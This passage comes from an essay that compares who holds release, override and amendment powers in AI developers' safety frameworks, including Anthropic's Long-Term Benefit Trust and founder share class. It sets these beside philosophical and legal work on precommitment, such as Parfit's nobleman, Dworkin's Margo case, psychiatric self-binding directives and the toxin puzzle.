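If Northmoor adopted this arrangement, its testers would send their results to an outside committee before the chief executive saw them. The committee would recommend releasing or holding the model, and the board could reject the recommendation only by publishing its reasons. The comparison is weakest at the board's decision. NIH had no product to sell, and a drug company that ignores its committee still needs a regulator's approval before it can market the drug, while few AI developers face a requirement that strict.

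### Who holds the powers at three developers

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring the trigger met | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, using staff assessments | Safety Advisory Group assesses; chief executive or a delegate has the final say | The company, using its own evaluations |
| Invoking an override | Chief executive and officer | Chief executive or delegate | No separate procedure |
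| Approving it | Chief executive and officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body judges whether the safety case is adequate |
| Amending the text | Chief executive and officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust | Advisory group recommends; chief executive or delegate decides | No named approver |
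| Objecting | Staff reports, external reviewers in some cases, and the Trust | Staff reports and the board's safety committee | No dedicated channel |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has a part in all five powers. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic limits the conflict of interest by letting staff report anonymously, or to an executive who does not answer to the officer. Staff can take complaints about the officer to a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports of violations, including those the company could not substantiate.

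In ordinary cases, the board and the Trust learn of a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The board and the Trust need to approve it only if marginal risk "plays a major role", and the policy doesn't specifically assign anyone to decide whether it does. In practice, the chief executive and the officer probably decide, and they could avoid needing that approval by basing their case mainly on the model's benefits.

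External reviewers can criticise a decision but cannot block it. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company could therefore act before the review is finished, though it hopes reviews will be complete before the board and the Trust consider a report. The RSP also provides for an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

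OpenAI gives more power to its chief executive. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objects too often could lose the seat. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". If OpenAI wanted to lower its safeguards because a rival had weaker ones, it would use this ordinary process, whereas Anthropic would need its board and Trust to approve a comparable decision.

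The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the company's decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, gives the directors of its Irish subsidiary an oversight role for the European Union. Material changes also go to the Irish directors and the committee "for oversight", but the framework does not clearly require their consent.

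*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, predicts that the company will do whatever its leadership wants. The reviewer does not expect the advisory group, the committee or the board to object successfully. The reviewer also points out that OpenAI ignored an earlier commitment to have independent auditors check its test results.

OpenAI's board used its strongest power once, in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision, as Fortune (2026) recounts. The board had the legal authority to remove Altman but could not have run the company without its staff. A body that may have to overrule a popular chief executive faces the same difficulty.

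An overseer can also be too hard to remove. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board that could damage its parent company, Unilever, and that Unilever could not easily replace. Seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in a dispute over one of the board's decisions. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, called the arrangement ill-considered. A body that can veto AI releases should therefore answer to somebody, preferably not the executives it supervises.

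Google DeepMind's framework gives much less detail about who decides. In February 2025, the company named several councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that might review its response when a model came near a dangerous capability level. None is independent of the company, and the framework doesn't specify what happens if the councils disagree.

### Who can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust

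Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The Trust now holds one special share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company intends the Trust to have five independent trustees.

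The Trust can also remove the directors it elects, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the board amended the RSP to take away the Trust's veto over a risky release, the Trust could replace four directors, and the new majority might restore the veto. The prospect of being replaced might deter the directors, but if it didn't, the model could be in use before the new board met.

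Anthropic originally let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as a check on the trustees. The required majority would grow over time because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) says that before November 2025, one of two routes to such a change required 75 percent of a defined part of the voting power, though the wiki's automated fact check rated this claim only partly correct.

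Anthropic rearranged these powers before listing its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special share class for the founders. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Other employees receive shares that vote only on limited matters.

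A majority of the founders directs their joint share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. There are seven founders, so any four can outvote all the public shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

This protects the Trust from outside investors who want faster releases. It offers much less protection from Anthropic's own leaders, because the chief executive and the president are two of the seven founders. The president also sits on the board committee for nominations and governance. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) says Nasdaq allows this because it exempts "controlled" companies from its usual independence rule.

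The arrangement could work well if the founders are more cautious than investors would be, and their willingness to delay a model this year is some evidence that they are. It is a weak safeguard if the founders themselves want to override a rule. Their reasons, such as staying ahead of less careful rivals, may be sincere but wrong.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it still looks like a body focused on good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. To approve a release on grounds of marginal risk, the trustees would have to compare rivals' safeguards with Anthropic's, so they would depend heavily on company briefings or the outside reviews they can demand.

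### Objections from outside the chain of command

Employees have used their power to object more often than other parties have. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Anthropic now promises that no agreement will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

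But employees also have a financial interest. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days. An employee who reports a serious breach during that period may lower the value of her own holdings and her colleagues'. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their collective power to bring back the chief executive after the board removed him.

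US law lets investors who buy shares in an offering sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A false claim that a safeguard was in place could therefore be expensive for the company, but phrases such as "we will strive" are hard to prove false. Investors can recover only their own losses, and a company that openly admits its safeguards are weak has not misled them.

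Anthropic's listing did make another route, a shareholder lawsuit, easier to use. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose. Shareholders can sue if it neglects this duty, but only if together they own at least 2 percent of its shares or, once it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At the offering price of $83, 2 percent of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, so the threshold fell to $2 million, or roughly 24,100 shares, which many more investors can meet. They would still struggle to win, because Delaware courts defer heavily to informed directors with no personal interest in a decision. Members of the public who own no shares cannot sue.

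State officials have achieved more than investors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds allowed it. They do not have the same leverage over an ordinary company, because it came from their authority to supervise charities, and a charity controls OpenAI.

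Enforcing a published framework is harder because the developer also interprets it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted that the text was unclear on this point. Only California's attorney general can take such a dispute to court under the act.

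Consumer-protection authorities have dealt with companies that rewrite their promises. In 2004, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, but it rented the information out anyway and later changed its privacy policy to allow this. The commission objected to the broken promise and to applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

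The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that advertised a safeguard and then dropped it for existing customers, though no authority seems to have brought such a case over a safety framework. It would be harder to apply to a promise about future models, because customers have not bought anything that depends on it. Most of the people a misused model could harm are not customers, so a case about misled buyers would address only a small part of the danger.

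## When earlier directives conflict with later preferences

Gateway's customers could object that another party had changed the terms. If a person gives instructions about her own future and later objects to them, nobody else is obviously at fault. Philosophers disagree about whether other people should follow her earlier or later wishes, but doctors and courts have had to choose.

### Parfit's Russian nobleman

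Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

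The nobleman's ideals do fade, and he asks his wife to revoke the document. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds his judgement. If you have promised never to give a friend cigarettes, his begging for one does not release you, because addiction clouds his judgement, much as the Sirens' song clouded Ulysses's. The nobleman has only become middle-aged and cynical, so the exception does not cover him. His wife can think she is still bound only if she thinks he is no longer, in the sense that matters, the man she made the promise to.

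Parfit argues that this view is reasonable. In his view, a person's survival consists of bodily and psychological links, and only the psychological ones matter morally. He calls direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention, *connectedness*, which comes in degrees. *Continuity* is a chain of such links, so a man who remembers nothing of a day twenty years ago can still be continuous with the person who lived through it. Parfit compares people with nations. Medieval and modern England share one history, but historians may treat them as successive nations where the connections are weak, and no further fact would prove the historians wrong.

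*Parfit and the Russians*, a reply to the paper, argues that this reasoning also counts against the young man. If one self cannot cancel a promise made to another, then one self should not be able to make commitments for another either, yet the young man is trying to commit his older self to giving up an inheritance. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. The young man's position is even weaker because he does not own the land yet.

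A defender of Parfit could answer that the promise binds the wife and not the older husband. She may owe something to the young man, as people do to the dead. This explains why she would feel disloyal if she consented, but not what entitles her to give away property that the older self inherited, if there are two selves.

### Margo's directive

The best-known medical example comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993). *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts how a medical student got to know Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that she had once signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

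Dworkin would follow the directive. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets it out, distinguishes two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying music. They lapse when the enjoyment does, so nobody owes an adult the dolls she wanted as a child. *Critical interests* are interests in getting what a person values, whether or not she experiences it, such as a parent's wish that her children prosper after her death. Margo's wish to avoid what she saw as the indignity of dementia was a critical interest, and Dworkin held that it is still hers, even though she no longer understands it. Philosophers call the authority of such earlier decisions *precedent autonomy*.

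He didn't think every loss of ability gives the earlier self this authority. Someone who can no longer weigh the risks of an operation may be able to run her daily life, and her present wishes still count. In his view, the earlier decision prevails only when she has lost the general ability to act from conviction or a sense of who she is.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a doctor's decision can affect only the present and the future. On this view, letting Margo die will not improve her past, so the doctor should ask what is good for Margo as she is now. The US President's Council on Bioethics reached a related conclusion, that no legal instrument can replace "wise and loving choices, made on the spot".

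Dworkin replied that people can still serve past interests. After a sailor dies, for example, his friends can look after his beloved wooden boat for his sake. But preserving the boat takes nothing from the sailor, whereas honouring Margo's directive would deprive her of a life she enjoys. Dworkin's argument also requires that her critical interests outweigh her present ones, and the boat example doesn't support that claim.

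Dresser's position also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a man refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds and then permanently loses consciousness. He no longer holds any convictions, so if only present and future interests count, his doctors could ignore the refusal immediately. Dresser could reply that honoring the refusal takes nothing from him that he could enjoy. That is a good answer for this patient, but it concedes that past wishes can matter when no present interest opposes them.

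Dresser also used an argument close to Parfit's. If dementia breaks enough psychological links, the woman who signed the directive and the woman with pneumonia are different people, and the first has no more right than a stranger to refuse antibiotics for the second. The nobleman's wife treats the break between selves as a reason to obey the earlier self, while Dresser treats it as a reason to disregard the earlier self. So we cannot settle the matter with a theory of identity alone, because even if there are two selves, we still need to know what one may do to the other.

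Calling the patient someone new has other consequences that few people would accept, such as her having no claim on Margo's savings. The philosopher David DeGrazia points out that Margo could lose the abilities that make her a person without ceasing to exist. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept that she might cease to exist, but give her something like a property right over a successor who is not a person, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. The comparison is weak because the patient, unlike a corpse, can still be harmed.

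Jeff McMahan holds that a person with dementia remains the same individual, but that her earlier and later selves have less reason to care about each other as the links between them weaken. He still favours the earlier self, partly because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in continuing to live. Margo's happiness is evidence that she does have such an interest.

Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, noticed that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having values and putting them into practice. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease may care deeply about her family but be too confused to act on this. Dworkin would let her earlier values prevail, but Jaworska thinks her present values should, and that a carer's job is to help her act on them.

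But a patient may keep one value after losing another that used to restrain it. She might still care about generosity but have forgotten that she meant to provide for her daughter, and so give her savings to anyone who telephones. Jaworska herself makes a similar point about people who have never been competent. They may value something that would ruin everything else they value, so a carer should not treat that one value as decisive.

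Margo may simply enjoy her days without valuing anything in Jaworska's sense. In unpublished work, Jaworska argues that even then a patient's interest in staying alive can outweigh a serious earlier wish, because a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to a life that went well. Seana Shiffrin sets a lower threshold and would protect anyone who can still make choices and control her own experience. Dworkin's supporters can respond that choosing what to do this afternoon matters less than deciding what one's life should stand for. Even if that is right, it is hard to see why the earlier decision should always prevail when survival is at stake.

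### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Severe episodes of bipolar disorder come and go, so people with the disorder, unlike most people with dementia, often recover and tell us what they think of how we treated them. Some people with bipolar disorder write a *self-binding directive*, which asks clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time.

The Netherlands introduced a law on these directives in 2008 and replaced it in 2020. Under the 2020 statute (published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publication service), a patient aged sixteen or over draws up the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. They write down the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care, what that care may be, how long it may last and what will end it. An independent doctor or another approved expert certifies whether she is able to judge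 her own interests.

She can change or withdraw it by repeating the same steps, including getting a certificate. She would struggle to get one during a manic episode, so in practice she can withdraw it only while she is well.

Even with a valid directive, clinicians need legal permission to treat a patient against her will. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the normal route, in which a public prosecutor petitions a judge. The judge considers whether the patient has a mental disorder, whether it creates a risk of harm and whether the care is proportionate. In an emergency, the mayor can authorise temporary care. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, reports that getting permission under a self-binding directive can take more than four weeks. This delay defeats much of the purpose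 of these directives, since people write them largely to get treatment early.

Few Dutch patients have a self-binding directive. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most interviewees thought the directives increased patients' autonomy. Some also thought the directives could prevent compulsory care by reminding patients of what they had wanted, so that they accepted treatment voluntarily. The study recruited people with experience of these directives, so we can learn little from it about patients who considered one and decided against it.

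The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023) requires each patient to state, when she signs a directive, whether she wants to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. If she gives up that power, a hospital may admit her over her objection, but only after two professionals find that she lacks capacity and one of them records in writing that nothing less restrictive would work. If she appointed an agent to decide for her, the agent must also consent.

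A person who asks for a finding about her capacity must get it within 48 hours. Otherwise, the law treats her as having capacity, and the hospital loses its power over her. The directive can authorise no more than 14 days in hospital in any 21-day period.

Washington law also limits how far the directive binds her. If she both asks to leave and acts on it, perhaps by walking to the door, staff must discharge her and may not restrain her. They can then hold her only under the ordinary rules on involuntary commitment, which also apply to people without directives.

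A person who has made a directive can revoke it in writing at any time while she has capacity. If she only refuses a treatment it calls for, she waives that provision for that occasion and the directive stays in force. The statute therefore distinguishes overriding a directive from withdrawing it, which few AI developers' policies do.

### What people with bipolar disorder want

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK had sent to its mailing list. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis, 719 (77 percent) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 were ambivalent and 90 were against it.

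The researchers could analyse the reasons that 565 people gave. Of the 463 supporters among them, 411 (89 percent) wrote that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. They mostly described a definite change after which they could not make treatment decisions properly. Such a change matters because critics fear that doctors will use a directive too early, while the patient can still decide for herself. Only twelve people, six of them supporters, raised that worry.

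Of the 65 opponents, 26 wrote that what they think when ill is still valid, and 26 thought that overruling it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. Half had practical concerns, such as a plan going out of date. Experience of coercion does not seem to have turned people against the idea, since 36 percent of supporters had been through compulsory detention, compared with 25 percent of opponents.

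The survey is weaker evidence than it first appears. Only 5.6 percent of the charity's mailing list completed it, counting carers, and people who join such a list may differ from other patients. The question began with the remark that some people think such statements are a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. More importantly, most respondents were probably well when they answered. Their answers show that people want this power over their later selves, which few doubted, but not that those later selves consent to it. Patients' views after compulsory treatment would be better evidence. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later considered their treatment justified.

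### The Dutch euthanasia case

In 2016, a Dutch nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. According to a summary by the lawyer Esther Pans (2022), the woman had requested euthanasia in writing in 2012 and 2015. In the later request, she asked for it when she herself thought the time was right, but by 2016 she could no longer make that judgement. She had recently moved into the home, where she was confused, angry and frightened, and cried a great deal. She sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, then carried out the euthanasia.

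Dutch prosecutors charged a doctor with murder for performing euthanasia on a patient with advanced dementia who had earlier requested it in writing. A district court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) agreed with its reasoning on 21 April 2020. The Supreme Court held that a doctor may act on a written request when the patient can no longer express their will, provided that the request specifically covers advanced dementia. The doctor may use evidence beyond the wording to interpret the request. The patient must also be suffering unbearably without prospect of improvement, and the court saw reason for the doctor to consult two independent doctors beforehand instead of one. A review committee checks each case afterwards.

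What she says or does may still prevent the euthanasia, but only if it shows that her condition is not the one she described in her request. The court treated protests from a patient with dementia as evidence about whether the trigger has occurred, rather than as a new decision that cancels the old one. A patient who says "not yet" may be reporting that her life is still bearable, or may no longer understand the question, and the doctor has to work out which.

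A disciplinary tribunal had given the doctor a warning because it thought the text left no room for interpretation. The court rejected that view too, but according to its statement, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, appeals of this kind do not change the outcome for the people involved.

The ruling allows doctors to perform such euthanasia but does not require them to. The Associated Press (2020) reported that doctors had already done so on rare occasions. Pans quotes a complaint that lawyers think it is possible, while doctors think it isn't and won't do it.

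| | Dutch self-binding directive | Washington directive | Dutch euthanasia request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The circumstances she described, in which she needs compulsory care to prevent serious harm | Incapacity, or symptoms and events she chose; admission over her objection requires incapacity | Advanced dementia as she described it, inability to express her will, and unbearable suffering |
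| Test for revocation | The same steps as signing, including a certificate of capacity | A written statement while she has capacity; during incapacity, only if she reserved that right | A competent change of mind; later, words or behaviour showing that her condition does not fit the request |
| Who decides | A judge, or the mayor in an emergency | Two professionals, or a court if she or her agent asks | A doctor, after consulting two others |

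Dutch euthanasia law requires both an earlier request and present suffering, so a case would have to satisfy both Dworkin and Dresser. Margo would not have qualified, because she was happy. But her directive only refused treatment. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that advance refusals have been binding in the Netherlands since 1995, unless the patient has a mental health condition and meets the criteria for compulsory psychiatric care. Dutch law may therefore give a contented patient more protection from her earlier request for euthanasia than from her earlier refusal of antibiotics, though following either could lead to her death.

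### Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

Judges and doctors decide whether other people should hold someone to her plan, while decision theorists ask whether she has reason to follow it when nobody makes her. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen compared two ways of dealing with a foreseeable change of preference. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and either gives up on plans she would abandon or spends resources on binding herself to them. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, so she gets the same result without spending resources to bind herself.

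Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) makes it hard to see how anyone could do this. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable device detects the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, whether or not you then drink. Kavka rules out side bets like the one Schelling's house buyer made.

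Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. By the afternoon you have either received the million or missed it, and in both cases drinking leaves you $10,000 worse off. You know this at midnight, so you know that you will have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that you cannot form the intention even if you want to, because intending depends on having reasons to act, not on rewards for intending. This is the time inconsistency problem again, with only one person involved.

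David Gauthier thought in the 1990s that a rational person would drink, because he believed you should carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Someone who forms the intention and drinks ends up $990,000 better off than someone who never forms it. Under the same rule, you should abandon a threat that has failed, since carrying it out usually leaves you worse off than if you had never made it.

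Bratman, the planning theorist, disagreed about the toxin. He asked how you would feel looking back at the end of the plan. In one of his examples, a pianist who performs after dinner has decided to stop at one glass of wine. When the wine is in front of her, she would rather have a second glass, but she would regret it after the performance, so she has reason to stick to her plan. In the toxin case, you would not regret not drinking the toxin, because you would have the money and feel fine. Bratman therefore thought it rational not to drink, and accepted that a clear-thinking person would miss out on the million.

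Bratman's test seems closer to how people ought to treat their own resolutions, because it depends on what they still care about. Gauthier's test gives better results when others can read our intentions reliably, but few people are ever in that situation.

None of these theories would persuade the older nobleman. McClennen defended resolute choice largely as a form of cooperation from which earlier and later selves both gain, and the older man gains nothing. By his present standards he would be better off if he had never signed, so he fails Gauthier's condition. He would also regret giving the land away, so he fails Bratman's. Each theory explains why someone should resist a temporary change in what she wants, but a permanent change in her values is a different problem.

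Schelling considered what an outsider should do when a person's earlier and later wishes conflict. In one of his examples, a woman asks her obstetrician before labour not to give her an anaesthetic, then asks for it during delivery. Schelling saw no general rule that the earlier or calmer self is the real one. If this is her first child, she now knows how much labour hurts, which she did not know when she made the earlier request. If it is her third, she already knew, and the obstetrician has more reason to keep refusing. Even then, he would have to weigh her earlier reasons against her present ones while she is in pain.

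### Knowledge, values and impaired judgement

These cases are easier to compare if we ask what has changed between the two decisions.

| What has changed | Example | Whose decision should normally prevail |
|---|---|---|
| She knows more | A woman refused a drug because of a side effect, and doctors have since found a way to prevent it | The later one |
| She values different things | The nobleman stops caring about the peasants | Neither automatically |
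| Her judgement is impaired | A patient refuses treatment during a manic episode that she planned for | The earlier one, until she recovers |

When someone changes their mind because they have learned new facts, the later decision has the stronger claim, since the earlier self would have wanted those facts too. Impairment favours the earlier decision because the later refusal does not come from weighing reasons. If the person's values have changed, both selves can reason well, so the choice between them depends on who bears the burden, whether other people have relied on the promise, and whether the later self has another way out. The peasants, for example, have a stronger claim if they turned down other land because they expected the nobleman's.

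Under Washington's statute, a patient has capacity if she can understand the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and can communicate a decision. This holds even if she refuses treatment and her refusal contradicts everything she used to believe. An unwelcome conclusion is not evidence of impairment. Whether she later changes her mind back is also informative. Refusing treatment in four episodes, and being glad each time afterwards to have been treated, is much better evidence of impairment than a single change of mind that never reverses.

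These categories are easy to confuse. One opponent in Gergel's survey enjoyed being manic, found it productive and regarded depression as far more destructive. The respondent apparently held this view when well, so psychiatrists who called it a symptom would be mistaking a disagreement with doctors about the value of mania for a conflict between a well self and an ill one. A directive covering only depression would respect that view.

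In practice, people's values often change along with their judgement or knowledge. Mania can impair someone's judgement and alter what she cares about, and new knowledge can also change people's values. If a man who has managed an estate for ten years no longer wants to divide it, he may have learned that dividing it would ruin the peasants, or he may have grown used to being rich, and he might not know which.

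### The earlier-self test

Many of these cases differ in whether the earlier self would have agreed to the override if she had known the new evidence but kept her own values. If she would have, the override carries out her purpose even though it breaks her instruction. If she would not have, whoever wants the override has to defend a change of values or show that the original decision was never hers to make.

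Suppose a woman writes a directive instructing doctors to give her lithium when she becomes manic and to ignore her refusals. She later becomes manic and refuses all treatment, and blood tests show that her kidneys are failing, which lithium could make worse. She wrote the directive to protect her health, so she would have agreed to a different drug, but not to going untreated, because she foresaw that she would refuse treatment. The test therefore supports overriding her choice of drug but not her instruction to ignore her refusals. Washington's statute leads to the same result, since it excuses clinicians from any provision that would breach the accepted standard of care and requires them to follow the rest.

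Margo's case is much harder. Her family has learned that she is happy, but whether that justifies an override depends on why she refused treatment. If she expected dementia to be frightening and miserable, she was wrong about her own case and would probably have agreed to the antibiotics had she known. If she thought a life without self-awareness was not worth prolonging however pleasant it felt, she had already allowed for being happy, and the test gives no ground for an override.

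Dresser and Jaworska would fairly object that the test assumes what they dispute, which is that the woman's earlier values should still govern her when she no longer has them. A negative answer shows only that the override needs some other justification, such as Jaworska's claim that survival can outweigh the wish for a dignified ending.

The test is also open to wishful thinking, because no one can ask the earlier self. A daughter who cannot bear to lose her mother will tend to remember that she feared misery, while a son who is paying for the nursing home may remember that she prized her dignity. Someone with nothing to gain should therefore apply the test, and give more weight to what Margo wrote or said at the time than to what her relatives now think she would have wanted. Margo could have made this far easier by adding one sentence to her directive on whether it should apply even if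 she seemed happy.

If nobody can find out her reasons, wrongly withholding the antibiotics is a worse mistake than wrongly giving them. Her doctors can treat this pneumonia and still follow the directive when the next infection comes, but if they withhold the antibiotics and she dies, they cannot correct the error. That is a good reason to treat her once while her family looks for evidence, but not to treat her every time, since the same argument would apply to each new infection and nobody would ever follow her directive.

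## Whether a developer may legitimately release itself

Margo's directive concerned her own life, whereas a developer's safety commitment mostly protects people outside the company, who have no part in writing or dropping it. The people who wrote it may also have left the company by the time someone wants to drop it.

### Whether a group can bind itself

Elster begins his chapter on constitutions with Spinoza, who pointed out that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal established laws. Hobbes had denied that a sovereign could bind himself in this way. He argued that whoever can impose a duty can also lift it, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

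Elster's later view is that constitutions mostly bind others, such as political opponents and later generations. Ulysses had ropes to hold him to the mast, but a society is not a single person, and usually nothing outside it holds it to its constitution. In *Parchment and Politics*, a Harvard Law Review article, Daryl Levinson asks what the equivalent of the ropes would be, and why a popular president would obey a limit that stands in his way.

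Little will stop a company from dropping a voluntary safety policy except the anger of people who believed it. Karnofsky complained that people had come to treat the RSP as a set of hard commitments that Anthropic could hardly revise. Mowshowitz replied that this reaction was the enforcement mechanism.

The legal theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional precommitment in 1988 by arguing that it gives people powers as well as limits. A country cannot hold an election until somebody has settled who may vote and how to count the votes. People who inherit those rules can then choose policies, including ones their ancestors would have opposed. This argument works best for rules about procedure. It would support Northmoor in fixing who runs its tests and who sees the results, but it gives less support to a fixed outcome such as a compulsory pause. Anthropic's 2026 revision dropped the pause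 and kept internal oversight, the part that Holmes's argument defends best.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron objected that the comparison with Ulysses treats the later decision as a kind of madness. He imagined a woman torn between rival religious views who settles on one, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the keys, telling the friend never to return them. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for the keys. She is not drunk or bewitched, so a friend who refuses is taking sides in an argument she is still having with herself. Waldron thought a constitution does something similar when it adopts one side of a reasonable disagreement about rights and prevents a vote from changing it.

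Informed people disagree about whether one developer pausing alone would make the world safer. The AI researcher known as davidad called voluntary slowdowns a nice idea in 2024 but thought by 2026 that racing was the right move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models and campaign for a pause. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do settles this disagreement in advance, as Waldron feared. But Waldron wanted citizens to settle such questions by voting, and when a company drops a commitment, its own leaders decide. His argument is a better reason to give the decision to a legislature than to let the company release itself.

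Like a country, a company has leaders who change, members who disagree, and decisions that affect people who never agreed to them. At Anthropic, the leaders have changed less than the staff. The seven co-founders still hold most of the votes, while Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, joined full-time only in January 2025. The biggest difference from a democracy is that most of the people at risk have no vote. They also can't avoid the effects of the models the company releases, whereas employees who dislike a decision can at least resign.

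### When a policy becomes a promise

Suppose Northmoor states on its website that it tests every dangerous model for thirty days. Readers should expect a company to revise its policies sometimes. But suppose a recruiter also tells an engineer who is hesitating over a job there that Northmoor will never skip the test and that she can hold the company to this. She turns down another offer that pays $50,000 a year more, and a year later Northmoor drops the rule.

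In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains promises through the expectations they create. Even without a promise, he argues, people must take care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations that could cause them significant loss. Anyone who has created such an expectation, deliberately or carelessly, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A stricter duty applies when someone deliberately assures another person that she will do something, the other person wants that assurance, and both understand this. She must then do it unless the other person consents to her not doing it or she has a special justification.

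If the engineer had relied only on the website, Northmoor could probably have met its duty by warning her while the other offer was still open. But the recruiter gave her his assurance to persuade her, and both of them knew it. If he was entitled to speak for the company, Northmoor needs her consent or a strong justification to release itself. A line on the website that lets it change its policies is not enough, unless the recruiter mentioned that line.

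American courts sometimes protect people who rely on a promise even if they gave nothing in return. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), a grandfather gave his granddaughter a promissory note for $2,000 so that she would not have to work, and she left her job as a bookkeeper. After he died, his executor refused to pay. Nebraska's Supreme Court enforced the note because her grandfather had led her to give up her job.

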